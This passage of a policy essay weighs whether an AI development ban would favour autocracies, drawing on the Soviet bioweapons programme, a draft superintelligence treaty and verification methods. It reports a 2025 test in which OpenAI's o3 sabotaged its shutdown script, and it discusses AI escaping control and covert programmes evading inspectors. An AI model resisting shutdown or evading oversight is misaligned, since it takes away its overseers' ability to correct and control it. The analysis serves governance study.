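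In the invented example from earlier, harmful leakage left democracy D with a power of 95. Autocracy A starts at 100 and, without capture or a covert programme, stays ahead only while its leakage and its cost of enforcement add up to less than 5. A government could try different policies:

| Policy in A | Leakage | Cost of enforcement | A's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, with clear rules | 1 | 1 | 98 |
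| Lenient toward companies | 4 | 0.5 | 95.5 |
| Strict, with vague rules and harsh penalties | 1 | 5 | 94 |

Only the last policy leaves A behind D, and the lenient policy gives A almost no advantage. The best result comes from strict enforcement with clear rules. That requires officials who can tell tool AI from autonomous AI, and companies that trust them to do so. China's pattern of local protection followed by sudden campaigns makes both less likely, though the leadership could do better with a few large laboratories that it watches closely.

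D would also lose something to enforcement, which the table leaves out. If D lost 1 unit to enforcement and still had 5 units of leakage, it would end at 94, the same as A under its worst policy. The available studies don't show which side would lose more. They measure revenue, patents, citations and the number of venture deals, which would each have to be converted into relative power, and almost all of them cover only China.

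A government that wanted the benefits of both approaches could also police small developers harshly while giving a few trusted firms room to experiment, with officials inside those firms deciding which work is lawful. The trusted firms would have less to fear from an inspector's mistake, so they would over-comply less. They would also be well placed to build autonomous AI for the state.

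## The Soviet biological weapons programme

The second common reply is that national power depends on state programmes, so it matters little which country has more private actors breaking the ban. The best-documented case of a state violating a ban is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, greatly expanded its programme at about the same time, and hid it for nearly two decades.

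Private actors have hardly mattered under this treaty. The best-known private violator, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s but failed to cause the mass deaths it wanted. In the earlier invented example's terms, L<sub>D</sub> and L<sub>A</sub> were both close to zero, and the outcome depended almost entirely on S<sub>A</sub>, the value of the autocracy's covert programme.

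### A treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up its own biological weapons first, on 25 November 1969. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), President Nixon limited American work to defence, such as immunisation, and warned that germ warfare could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then.

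According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), that draft would have banned research and included on-site verification. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971, then agreed to negotiate, and the two superpowers deleted both provisions. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on vaccines and other protection. It gives governments no right to inspect the laboratories of a country they suspect of cheating.

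According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the documents are still secret. Both accounts place the decision before the signing.

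### Who wanted the expansion

Zilinskas traces the decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetics. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly remarked that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, needed a reason to keep it going because some officers thought that it achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and the new technology gave him one.

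Both men could argue that the Americans were cheating. Soviet officials visited a former American weapons site in August 1972 and complained that their tour was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get funding.

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a secret weapons programme was continuing. They had been contradicting the president's policy for more than a year when the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists'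 account of a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports their view that the deception may have reinforced Soviet distrust. Leitenberg later concluded from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it hadn't affected the decision.

An AI ban could face the same mixture of real fear and self-interest. Engineers who wanted funding for autonomous systems, and officers who wanted to use them, would only have to persuade their leaders that the other side was cheating. Without inspections, nobody could easily disprove that claim.

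### Biopreparat and its cover story

Biopreparat, the largest part of the new programme, posed as a civilian organisation but answered to a directorate of the Soviet General Staff. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, so new laboratories and factories in the same field had an innocent explanation.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and three ministries, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the sites were standby factories for producing weapons before a major war. The book puts the staff at 65,000, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Other estimates vary widely, including one from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat whose figures appear in Issues in Science and Technology's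 *Bioweapons from Russia*, and a much lower one from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Estimate | People | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Leitenberg and Zilinskas | 65,000 | 40–50, plus the test site |
| Alibek (sites as counted by Issues in Science and Technology) | about 70,000 | 47 under civilian cover, plus 5 military |
| Federation of American Scientists | 25,000–32,000 | 20–30 |

The estimates probably differ partly because they count different people. According to the Federation, about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, and someone could reasonably leave them out of the count. Even by the lowest estimate, the secret programme was very large.

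The Soviet biologists didn't have to vanish into a classified programme, because they worked at institutes that had a civilian purpose and did some real civilian research. A government could hide autonomous AI in the same way inside a company that lawfully builds tool AI, where the researchers would keep their public job titles. Barnett's suggestion that people might notice if leading AI researchers vanished therefore looks weaker.

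### How the secret survived an epidemic

The programme was more secret than the Soviet nuclear arsenal because it was illegal. Zilinskas describes a special clearance that very few officials held, even in the General Staff. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners about military strategy, and the two volumes of results don't contain the word "biological". The public knew even less. *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, reported that the convention had taken effect but didn't print the provisions that set out what it banned.

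In April 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military microbiology institute in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American diplomats asked about the outbreak several times, and Soviet diplomats replied that such questions were harming the Biological Weapons Convention.

The outbreak, like the CFC-11 that drifted over Jeju, was physical evidence of a violation, but the evidence stayed in a city that foreigners couldn't visit. Local doctors and bereaved families had no independent newspaper to talk to and no court that would have ordered the army to open its records. Scientists who objected would have put their careers at risk, since Party committees had to approve appointments to institute posts, sometimes even the librarian's. No legislature could question the generals. In a democracy, any one of these channels might have been enough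 to expose the cover story, though officials could still have delayed this by classifying the evidence.

Foreign intelligence agencies didn't supply the missing information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the book, American intelligence on the programme was meagre and often of dubious value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s.

Secrecy also left the Soviet leadership only partly informed about the programme. Leitenberg found that military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo. Like the local officials in Hebei who hid polluting factories from Beijing, the people running the Soviet programme misled their central government, even though it was paying for their work. An autocrat who wanted to obey a ban might therefore have trouble finding out whether his own army was obeying it.

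### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

The cover finally failed because Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and knew about the weapons programme, defected to Britain in October 1989 (Leitenberg's date; Zilinskas gives March). British and American officials questioned him, and in the spring of 1990 their governments privately asked Moscow to end the programme.

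Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their officials raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about it. The Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986, under the name "Special Problems", and had planned to destroy the stockpiles while keeping everything else. Leitenberg attributes Gorbachev's failure to close the programme mainly to his weakness at the time, when he faced food shortages, independence movements and a turn toward hardliners in his own government.

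Under American pressure, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. In April he ordered it to end and promised to dismiss the officers in charge, but he never dismissed them. Alibek defected later that year, and in September Russia agreed to let British and American visitors into its military sites. Russian negotiators then argued over the terms until the talks stopped in 1996.

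Western aid programmes opened up the civilian institutes, but the three main military ones were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Exposure therefore ended part of the programme, but he says nobody outside knows whether it ever completely ended. Russia has since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and claims that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

Insiders rarely exposed the programme. Alibek put the number of scientists and engineers at Biopreparat at about 9,000. If that many had worked there throughout the 18 years before Pasechnik's defection, there would have been roughly 160,000 person-years of work per defector. At the same rate, a covert AI programme with 200 researchers would run for 800 years, on average, before one of them defected. If each researcher were a hundred times as likely to talk, the average wait would still be eight years.

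This calculation is based on a single event, and it overstates the wait because Biopreparat took years to grow and most of its staff knew only a small part of the work. But it suggests that inspectors shouldn't count on defectors to expose a small programme, particularly in a country that can stop its researchers from travelling.

### What Washington kept secret

Democracies also keep secrets in this field. On 4 September 2001 Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, a New York Times investigation, disclosed three American projects:

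- The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse and other parts it would have needed to work.
- The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see how easily a terrorist could do so, and had run it with harmless substitutes.
- The Pentagon was planning to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, so that it could test the American vaccine.

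The US government argued that the convention permits research for protection. At a briefing that day, the Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that lawyers had reviewed the work, that Congress had been briefed, and that nobody had yet started on the anthrax strain (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001). She said the secrecy was needed to keep information from hostile countries. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House also called the research purely defensive.

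Critics disagreed about how serious the problem was. A State Department official had argued internally that even a partial model of a germ bomb was a forbidden weapon. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, former chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to object if another country had done the same. James Leonard, who led the US delegation that negotiated the convention, judged the secret research "foolish, but not illegal".

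Oversight was also looser than Clarke implied. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon hadn't reported the Nevada factory to the White House, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on any of the projects. Like Gorbachev, Clinton didn't know everything his agencies were doing, though the matter was far smaller.

The disclosures came a few weeks after the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the convention. Administration officials told the Times that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Clarke denied any connection and said the protocol would have made defensive research very hard and exposed confidential business information. The Acronym Institute reports that the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, accepted the decision after officials showed him some of the secret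 work. So a democracy that probably wasn't building weapons refused inspections that might also have made Soviet-style cheating harder.

The American and Soviet programmes aren't comparable in size or purpose. The United States built models and planned tests, while the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people and kept weapons in stock. The American work was also exposed sooner, through reporting that no Soviet journalist could have done. The CIA project began in 1997, and reporters published the story four years later with help from officials who were willing to talk. By the time of the briefing, journalists had toured the Nevada factory.

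The comparison of four years with eighteen is only suggestive, because nobody can count the American secrets that never came out. Small projects are easier to hide than large ones, so the gap might have been wider if the two programmes had been the same size. Exposure also had little effect in the American case. The CIA had already ended its project, the government said it would go ahead with the anthrax work, and foreign governments barely reacted.

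Anyone enforcing an AI ban would face a similar dispute. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide grey area between the defensive work the convention permits and the offensive work it prohibits, especially in "threat assessment", in which a government studies a weapon to learn how to defend against it. A government could similarly build an autonomous AI system to learn how such systems attack computer networks. Unlike a model bomb with no fuse, the finished system would probably be usable, so a government that wanted to cheat would gain more from claiming that its work was defensive.

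### Did the violation make the Soviet Union more powerful?

The programme seems to have given Moscow little it could use. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the military produced could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The weapons in stock in 1990 were still older kinds, not products of the new research. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whom the weapons were meant for or when the army would have used them.

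Secrecy also kept the programme from working as a deterrent. A nuclear arsenal deters enemies because they know about it, but the Soviet Union couldn't threaten anyone with weapons it claimed not to have. The programme therefore gave the Soviet Union no influence over American policy in peacetime. It cost a great deal of money, occupied thousands of good scientists, and killed people in Sverdlovsk.

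Zilinskas also describes how the programme could have mattered in a war. The General Staff apparently hoped that secret weapons, against which nobody had prepared, would give it the advantage of surprise and leave the Soviet Union better placed to recover from a nuclear war. NATO countries would have been poorly protected. Europe and China were within range, and the standby factories could have greatly enlarged the stockpile. In a major war in the 1980s, the programme could have caused a catastrophe for which Western governments had made few plans.

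The two views mostly differ over how much weight to give a war that never came. Suppose the programme costs c, and would be worth G to its owner in a major war that has a probability w. Its expected value is then

S<sub>A</sub> = w·G − c.

With a cost of 3 and a wartime value of 100, the programme is worthwhile only if the chance of war is above 3 per cent. G may also have been much smaller than the generals hoped. Any victim with nuclear weapons could have retaliated with them, and a contagious disease could have spread back to the Soviet Union.

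A weapons programme can endanger other countries without giving its owner much power over them, for example if it collapses and its specialists take their skills abroad. After the Soviet collapse, Western officials worried that the programme's unpaid specialists would sell their skills. Iran reportedly offered some of them up to $5,000 a month, when senior scientists were supposed to earn about $100. Issues in Science and Technology cites Russian scientists who said at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran, though Leitenberg thinks almost no proliferation took place.

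Soviet science probably benefited somewhat. In 1974 the government ordered a broad civilian effort in biotechnology, and Zilinskas thinks the military decision helped make it possible. Ovchinnikov may have got more of what he wanted from the programme than the army did.

On this evidence, the second reply is right that a state can break a ban on a far larger scale than private actors can. It is less clear that this shifts relative power, because the largest known violation of the convention gave the Soviet Union a terrible weapon but no obvious way to benefit from it without going to war.

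### Why covert AI could be worth more

A biological weapon is useful only if its owner uses it or threatens to, and either could reveal the violation. But a government could use autonomous AI every day in peacetime to write software, search intercepted messages or design chips. It could then credit the results to human engineers or lawful tool AI, since a chip, for example, doesn't show who or what designed it.

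The benefits of a covert AI programme could also accumulate. If it raised its owner's power by 1 unit a year and stayed secret for 18 years, as the Soviet programme did, it would add 18 units, well above the 10 that put the autocracy ahead in the earlier example. Losing deterrence through secrecy, as Moscow did, would matter less, because most of the programme's value would come from work that outsiders didn't need to know about.

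A covert AI programme would have its own difficulties. The people who supply a large training site with electricity and equipment could reveal it. The most capable systems might also escape their owner's control, which would make building them a bad choice, as *The Manhattan Trap* suggests. If the government used the system widely, it would have to explain to more and more officials where such good work was coming from, and if it confined the system to a single laboratory, it would gain less. But if AI took over more of the research, the laboratory would need fewer people, and a foreign government could wait a very long time for one of them to defect.

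## The proposed superintelligence agreement and the charge that only democracies would obey it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, is largely about inspection, whereas the treaty that the Soviet Union broke gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories. The draft comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It assumes that the United States and China would lead the agreement without trusting each other to keep it.

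Dodge and Hochberg think agreements of this kind are hopeless because courts would make the United States keep its promises, but nobody would make China do the same. Democracies would then lose power by enforcing a ban that China could ignore.

### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft limits computation because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal everywhere, and training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval. The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit and had published the weights of many. The draft would let people keep using those models but would cap further training of each at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

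The draft is therefore narrower than a ban on autonomous AI, because anyone could still run an agent on an existing model. The scattered users who would account for much of the noncompliance under a wider ban would be breaking no rule. But the draft is stricter about training, since it would also restrict new tool AI unless the developer obtained an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

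Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. With 16 H100s, a small company could reach the lower limit of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP unnoticed in about a week, but it would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

The computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate the draft cites. The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and faster AI chips.

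| Part of the draft | What each government must do at home | How other governments would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Stop runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and report those above 10<sup>22</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors approve each reported run on site |
| Existing chips | Find every group larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days | Inspectors compare the chips with a register that governments update every 90 days |
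| New chips | Halt production that nobody can track | Monitors follow chips from the factory to the data centre |
| Use of chips | Switch off chips whose use nobody can verify | Inspectors use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work |
| Research | Set up an agency that warns researchers and punishes violators | Foreign officials interview researchers and work as auditors in high-risk organisations |

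In the second column, democracies and autocracies might differ in how well they police private actors. Under the draft, governments would search sales records, question data-centre technicians and run sting operations against smugglers. These powers help against a company that hides its chips, but not if the government itself is hiding them.

### A covert programme could have a veto

The draft acknowledges that moving chips into declared facilities may not be enough if a country deliberately undermines its own search. The draft relies on other governments' intelligence services, whistleblowers, and "challenge inspections" of suspected sites to catch such a country. A government would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another country could search vehicles leaving the site.

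Under the draft agreement, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The draft models this provision on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The agreement could easily adopt that rule, but the United States and China might then refuse to sign. The United States rejected inspections of biological laboratories in 2001, partly to protect its own secret projects.

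Another provision gives inspectors less physical access to data centres that matter for national security. Armies and intelligence agencies would probably insist on this, but a covert programme would be hardest to detect in one of their buildings.

The American and Chinese governments could also obstruct each other's lawful work. A training run between the two limits needs written approval from both countries' inspectors, and either side may refuse. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American drug company's model, and vice versa. States under the ban would still compete in tool AI, so these refusals could shift the balance between them even if everybody obeyed.

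If a state broke the agreement, others could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on its data centres. The threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against China or the United States because both have nuclear weapons. The main penalty for either would probably be the collapse of the agreement.

### Why Dodge and Hochberg expect China to gain

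Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why Beijing favours international limits on AI, only one of which involves cheating. They say China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to escape enforcement, and that it would treat an AI agreement the same way. As an example, they cite an article about the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment.

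Their other reason is that China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. China could gain this way even if it kept every promise. The draft concedes that it would give up the American lead in AI. The United States could no longer use its much larger stock of chips to train bigger models, but could still use them to run more copies of existing ones.

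The arguments about cheating and leakage are compatible if only the state cheats, and the earlier invented example shows how much each would matter. With 5 units of harmful leakage and no covert programme, democracy D stands at 95. If autocracy A has 1 unit of leakage and a covert programme worth 10, it ends at 109. Of A's 14-unit lead, 4 units come from the enforcement gap and 10 from the covert programme. If D's police stopped all its leakage without any other loss, A would still lead by 9, so better policing in the United States would do little about the danger that Dodge and Hochberg describe.

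The case of the foam makers only partly fits their claim that Party members would block compliance with the rules in China, because the officials who protected those companies were disobeying Beijing.

### How firmly do courts bind the American government?

American courts can often enforce a treaty only after Congress passes a statute to implement it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas didn't have to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The judgment bound the United States under international law, but no statute had made it binding on American courts. An AI agreement would therefore need a domestic law behind it before anyone could rely on American judges to enforce it.

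Even then, Congress can include an exception for the government. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as an example of how the United States made its companies comply with a treaty, but the same act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument is therefore stronger for American companies than for the American government. A company that broke a clear statute would face prosecutors, competitors and its own lawyers. A secret government project could avoid the courts for years because few people would know enough to sue, and officials could ask a judge to keep the evidence secret. The press is probably a more important check on such projects than the courts, as it was on the American biological projects.

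Some evidence in their own article fits poorly with their picture of an orderly West. They report that OpenAI's models remained available in China through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had nominally closed its service there, and that Chinese organisations sought restricted chips through American cloud companies. These cases show that a rule can fail in a democracy without anyone defying a court. They aren't evidence that Americans disobey clear laws, because they involved a company's policy and a gap in export rules.

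### Versailles and the Soviet record

Dodge and Hochberg base their historical case mainly on Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Each gets about a paragraph and one citation. They cite a 1950s book by the disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker for Germany and a 2025 State Department report on Russian violations for the Soviet Union. The report comes from a government with a side in the dispute.

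The German case doesn't fit the claim that democracies obey treaties and autocracies cheat. Germany was a parliamentary democracy in the 1920s, when its army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union in breach of the Versailles Treaty. In 1931 a German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky of treason and espionage because his magazine had exposed secret work on military aircraft, which the treaty banned. But Weimar Germany was a weak democracy, and many of its judges disliked the republic, so a stronger democracy might have behaved better.

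Germany is better evidence for another of their points, that other governments knew about the violations and did too little to stop them. Even if inspectors found an illegal data centre in China, the United States might do nothing for fear of a trade war or armed conflict.

The Soviet case supports them more strongly than their brief account suggests, because the biological weapons programme was a large, deliberate violation by an autocracy. They add that treaties kept the United States from learning about the restricted weapons, while a rival that cheated kept learning. The same could happen under the draft AI agreement, because its limits on research would leave engineers who obey it with less and less recent experience.

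They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, because some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. The draft carries a comparable risk because inspectors would see the code and data behind other countries' models and remember what they had read, even though they couldn't take storage devices away.

### Do democracies keep their agreements?

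Political scientists have studied this question mostly through monetary rules and alliances, and their results are mixed. Beth Simmons (2000), in *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs*, found that governments were more likely to keep their promises to the International Monetary Fund if they respected the rule of law at home, and also if neighbouring countries kept theirs. This partly supports Dodge and Hochberg, whose argument depends on courts more than on elections.

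In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon their allies, but so were major powers. The United States is both a democracy and a major power, so the first finding suggests it would be more reliable and the second suggests it would be less. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that elections bring to power new leaders and coalitions who may not want to honour an old promise.

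Another difficulty is that governments choose which agreements to sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that states often comply because a treaty requires little they wouldn't have done anyway, whereas an AI ban would require a great deal. Compliance with alliances and currency rules is also a poor guide to compliance with limits on secret weapons work, because everyone can see whether an ally has joined a war.

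Democracies sometimes leave treaties openly. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. It gave notice both times, as the treaties allowed. An American president elected ten years into an AI ban could do the same, and China would have to consider that before dismantling anything.

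Leaving an agreement openly usually harms a rival less than cheating, because the rival can respond at once. Even if democracies abandoned agreements as often as autocracies, they might gain less by it. The AI draft would make leaving especially unattractive, because a government would have to give a year's notice and either remove its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Few governments would do this willingly, so a state that wanted out would have a strong reason to cheat first. To prevent this, the draft suggests that the two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips.

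### When would cheating pay?

The draft answers the charge of cheating without assuming that either government is honest. It argues that a government will cheat only if it expects to gain, and that this depends on how likely others are to catch it and how dangerous the forbidden system would be to its owner.

Suppose that a successful covert project is worth G, that others discover it in time with probability q, and that discovery costs the government P. If nobody discovers it, there is a probability r that the system escapes control and costs its owner X. The expected value of cheating is then

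(1 − q)·(G − r·X) − q·P.

With G = 10, P = 20 and no danger of losing control, a government gains from cheating only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. If X = 50 and r is 10 per cent, the project is worth only 5 to the government if it stays secret, and a 20 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If r is 20 per cent, the government gains nothing from cheating even if nobody could catch it.

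*The Manhattan Trap* argues, in effect, that superintelligence belongs in the last group, since losing control of it would be worse than losing the race. But leaders would have to believe this. A scientist who wanted money for a covert project would tell them r was small, much as Soviet biologists promised their leaders a useful weapon.

Dodge and Hochberg don't do this calculation, but they describe relevant evidence. In a 2025 test, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They say such behaviour makes controlling the spread of advanced AI very important. Yet they recommend that the United States advance as fast as possible while denying technology to its rivals, which makes sense only if they think the Americans can keep r low.

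In these terms, their claim about autocracies is that China would have a stronger reason to cheat if its secrets were safer, which lowers q, or if exposure would hurt its leaders less at home, which lowers P. Inspections can raise q, but how much depends on whether inspectors are checking sites China has declared.

### What verification could find in a closed state

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one government could check another that is trying hard to deceive it. Scher also worked on the draft treaty, so the two documents aren't independent. The table combines their main methods.

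| Method | What it could reveal in a closed state | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips that have left a declared site | Sites that the government hasn't declared |
| Chips report their own location | A registered chip that has moved | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake the answer |
| Inspectors re-run samples of declared work | Training disguised as something else | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat the work |
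| Inspectors limit the connections between chips | Attempts to join declared chips for a large training run | Undeclared chips, and training methods that need less communication |
| Satellites and electricity data | Undeclared sites with roughly 10,000 chips or more | Small or well-disguised sites |
| Sales records | Chips that somebody bought but never declared | Smuggled chips, or sales that the state conceals |
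| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research, and hidden sites of any size | People who can't speak freely or leave the country |

The connection limits are the most promising of the technical methods. Chips that are training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers a user's question sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly but restrict the group's connection to the outside, so it could answer questions but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment. Most of the other technical methods need years of development, though physical inspections could replace some of them if inspectors had good access.

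All of this helps only with chips that inspectors can reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections, satellite images and suppliers' records among the ways to find undeclared chips, but warns that inspectors would struggle with well-guarded hidden sites, including underwater ones. Companies have already put data centres under water, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build them there on the scale that leading models require.

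The public still knows little about where the world's AI chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but had located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Epoch AI relied partly on permits and company documents, which are easier to get in an open country. Chinese officials could learn a lot about American data centres from newspapers and planning offices, while American officials would have to rely more on satellites and spies. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's view that an agreement would expose the two sides unequally.

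### How small could a useful secret project be?

A hidden site could break the draft's upper limit without being very large. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than twelve days. They would draw 1.5 megawatts at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and the hidden site would be far too small to be one of them.

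But a government would gain little by passing the limit, because better models already exist and it could lawfully run them. At the same rate, the 1,000 chips would need almost eight months to match GPT-4's training and more than thirty years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach that cap in about four months, but it would draw 150 megawatts, and according to the draft, a site of that size would be hard to hide. A state that tried to overtake the best existing models by computation alone would therefore run a serious risk of discovery.

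Secret research would change this. If a few good researchers kept cutting the necessary computation by a factor of three each year, then after four years the 1,000 chips could do work that originally required 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in less than five months. According to the draft, foreign intelligence might miss a small group working with ordinary hardware. Most leading researchers would be easier to follow, since the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 by the draft's estimate.

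*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, with a separate group for covert projects. In a closed state, many such checks would depend on people's willingness to talk. Under the draft agreement, a researcher's own government may send an observer to an interview with foreign officials. The stated purpose is to prevent misconduct, but a Chinese engineer would be unlikely to reveal a secret programme with a Chinese official in the room.

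The draft rates whistleblowers as "very useful" to foreign inspectors for finding groups of chips of every size down to 16. That looks optimistic, given that only one senior scientist defected from the Soviet programme in about eighteen years. The draft offers informants asylum and protection for their families, and AI researchers who feared superintelligence would have a personal reason to talk. But they would still have to get a message out of the country, and their families might have to leave too.

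China may also already have enough untracked chips. The draft estimates that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, so a government that seized them all could fill six clusters of 100,000. The chips would be easier to hide in many small sites, but training across those sites would be harder, which is why the draft restricts research into methods for training across sites.

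Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary regime because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any visible change in the equipment. This is a good objection to rules about how people use a model, but a weaker one to a limit on large training runs, which need many chips in one place for a long time. Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to control chips that are already abroad, so they evidently think governments can trace at least some of them.

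The objection would be strongest against a full ban on autonomous AI, because compliance would depend on how people use a model. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor the use of finished models because inspectors would have to know about every copy. A covert state programme could therefore run banned agents on existing models with much less risk of detection than if it trained a new one.

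### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the regular dialogue one on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government called it a dialogue on AI.

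On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that day that officials had held technical discussions and had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). The spoken promise to keep humans involved in military decisions came later that month, after the Shenzhen summit. None of these steps limits what either country may train.

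The draft's plan begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, and recommends hotlines between the two governments. The September agreement is roughly at that stage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the relationship may not allow much more now, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Even the incident channel needs domestic enforcement. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on which incidents to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week after Bessent's speech that no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

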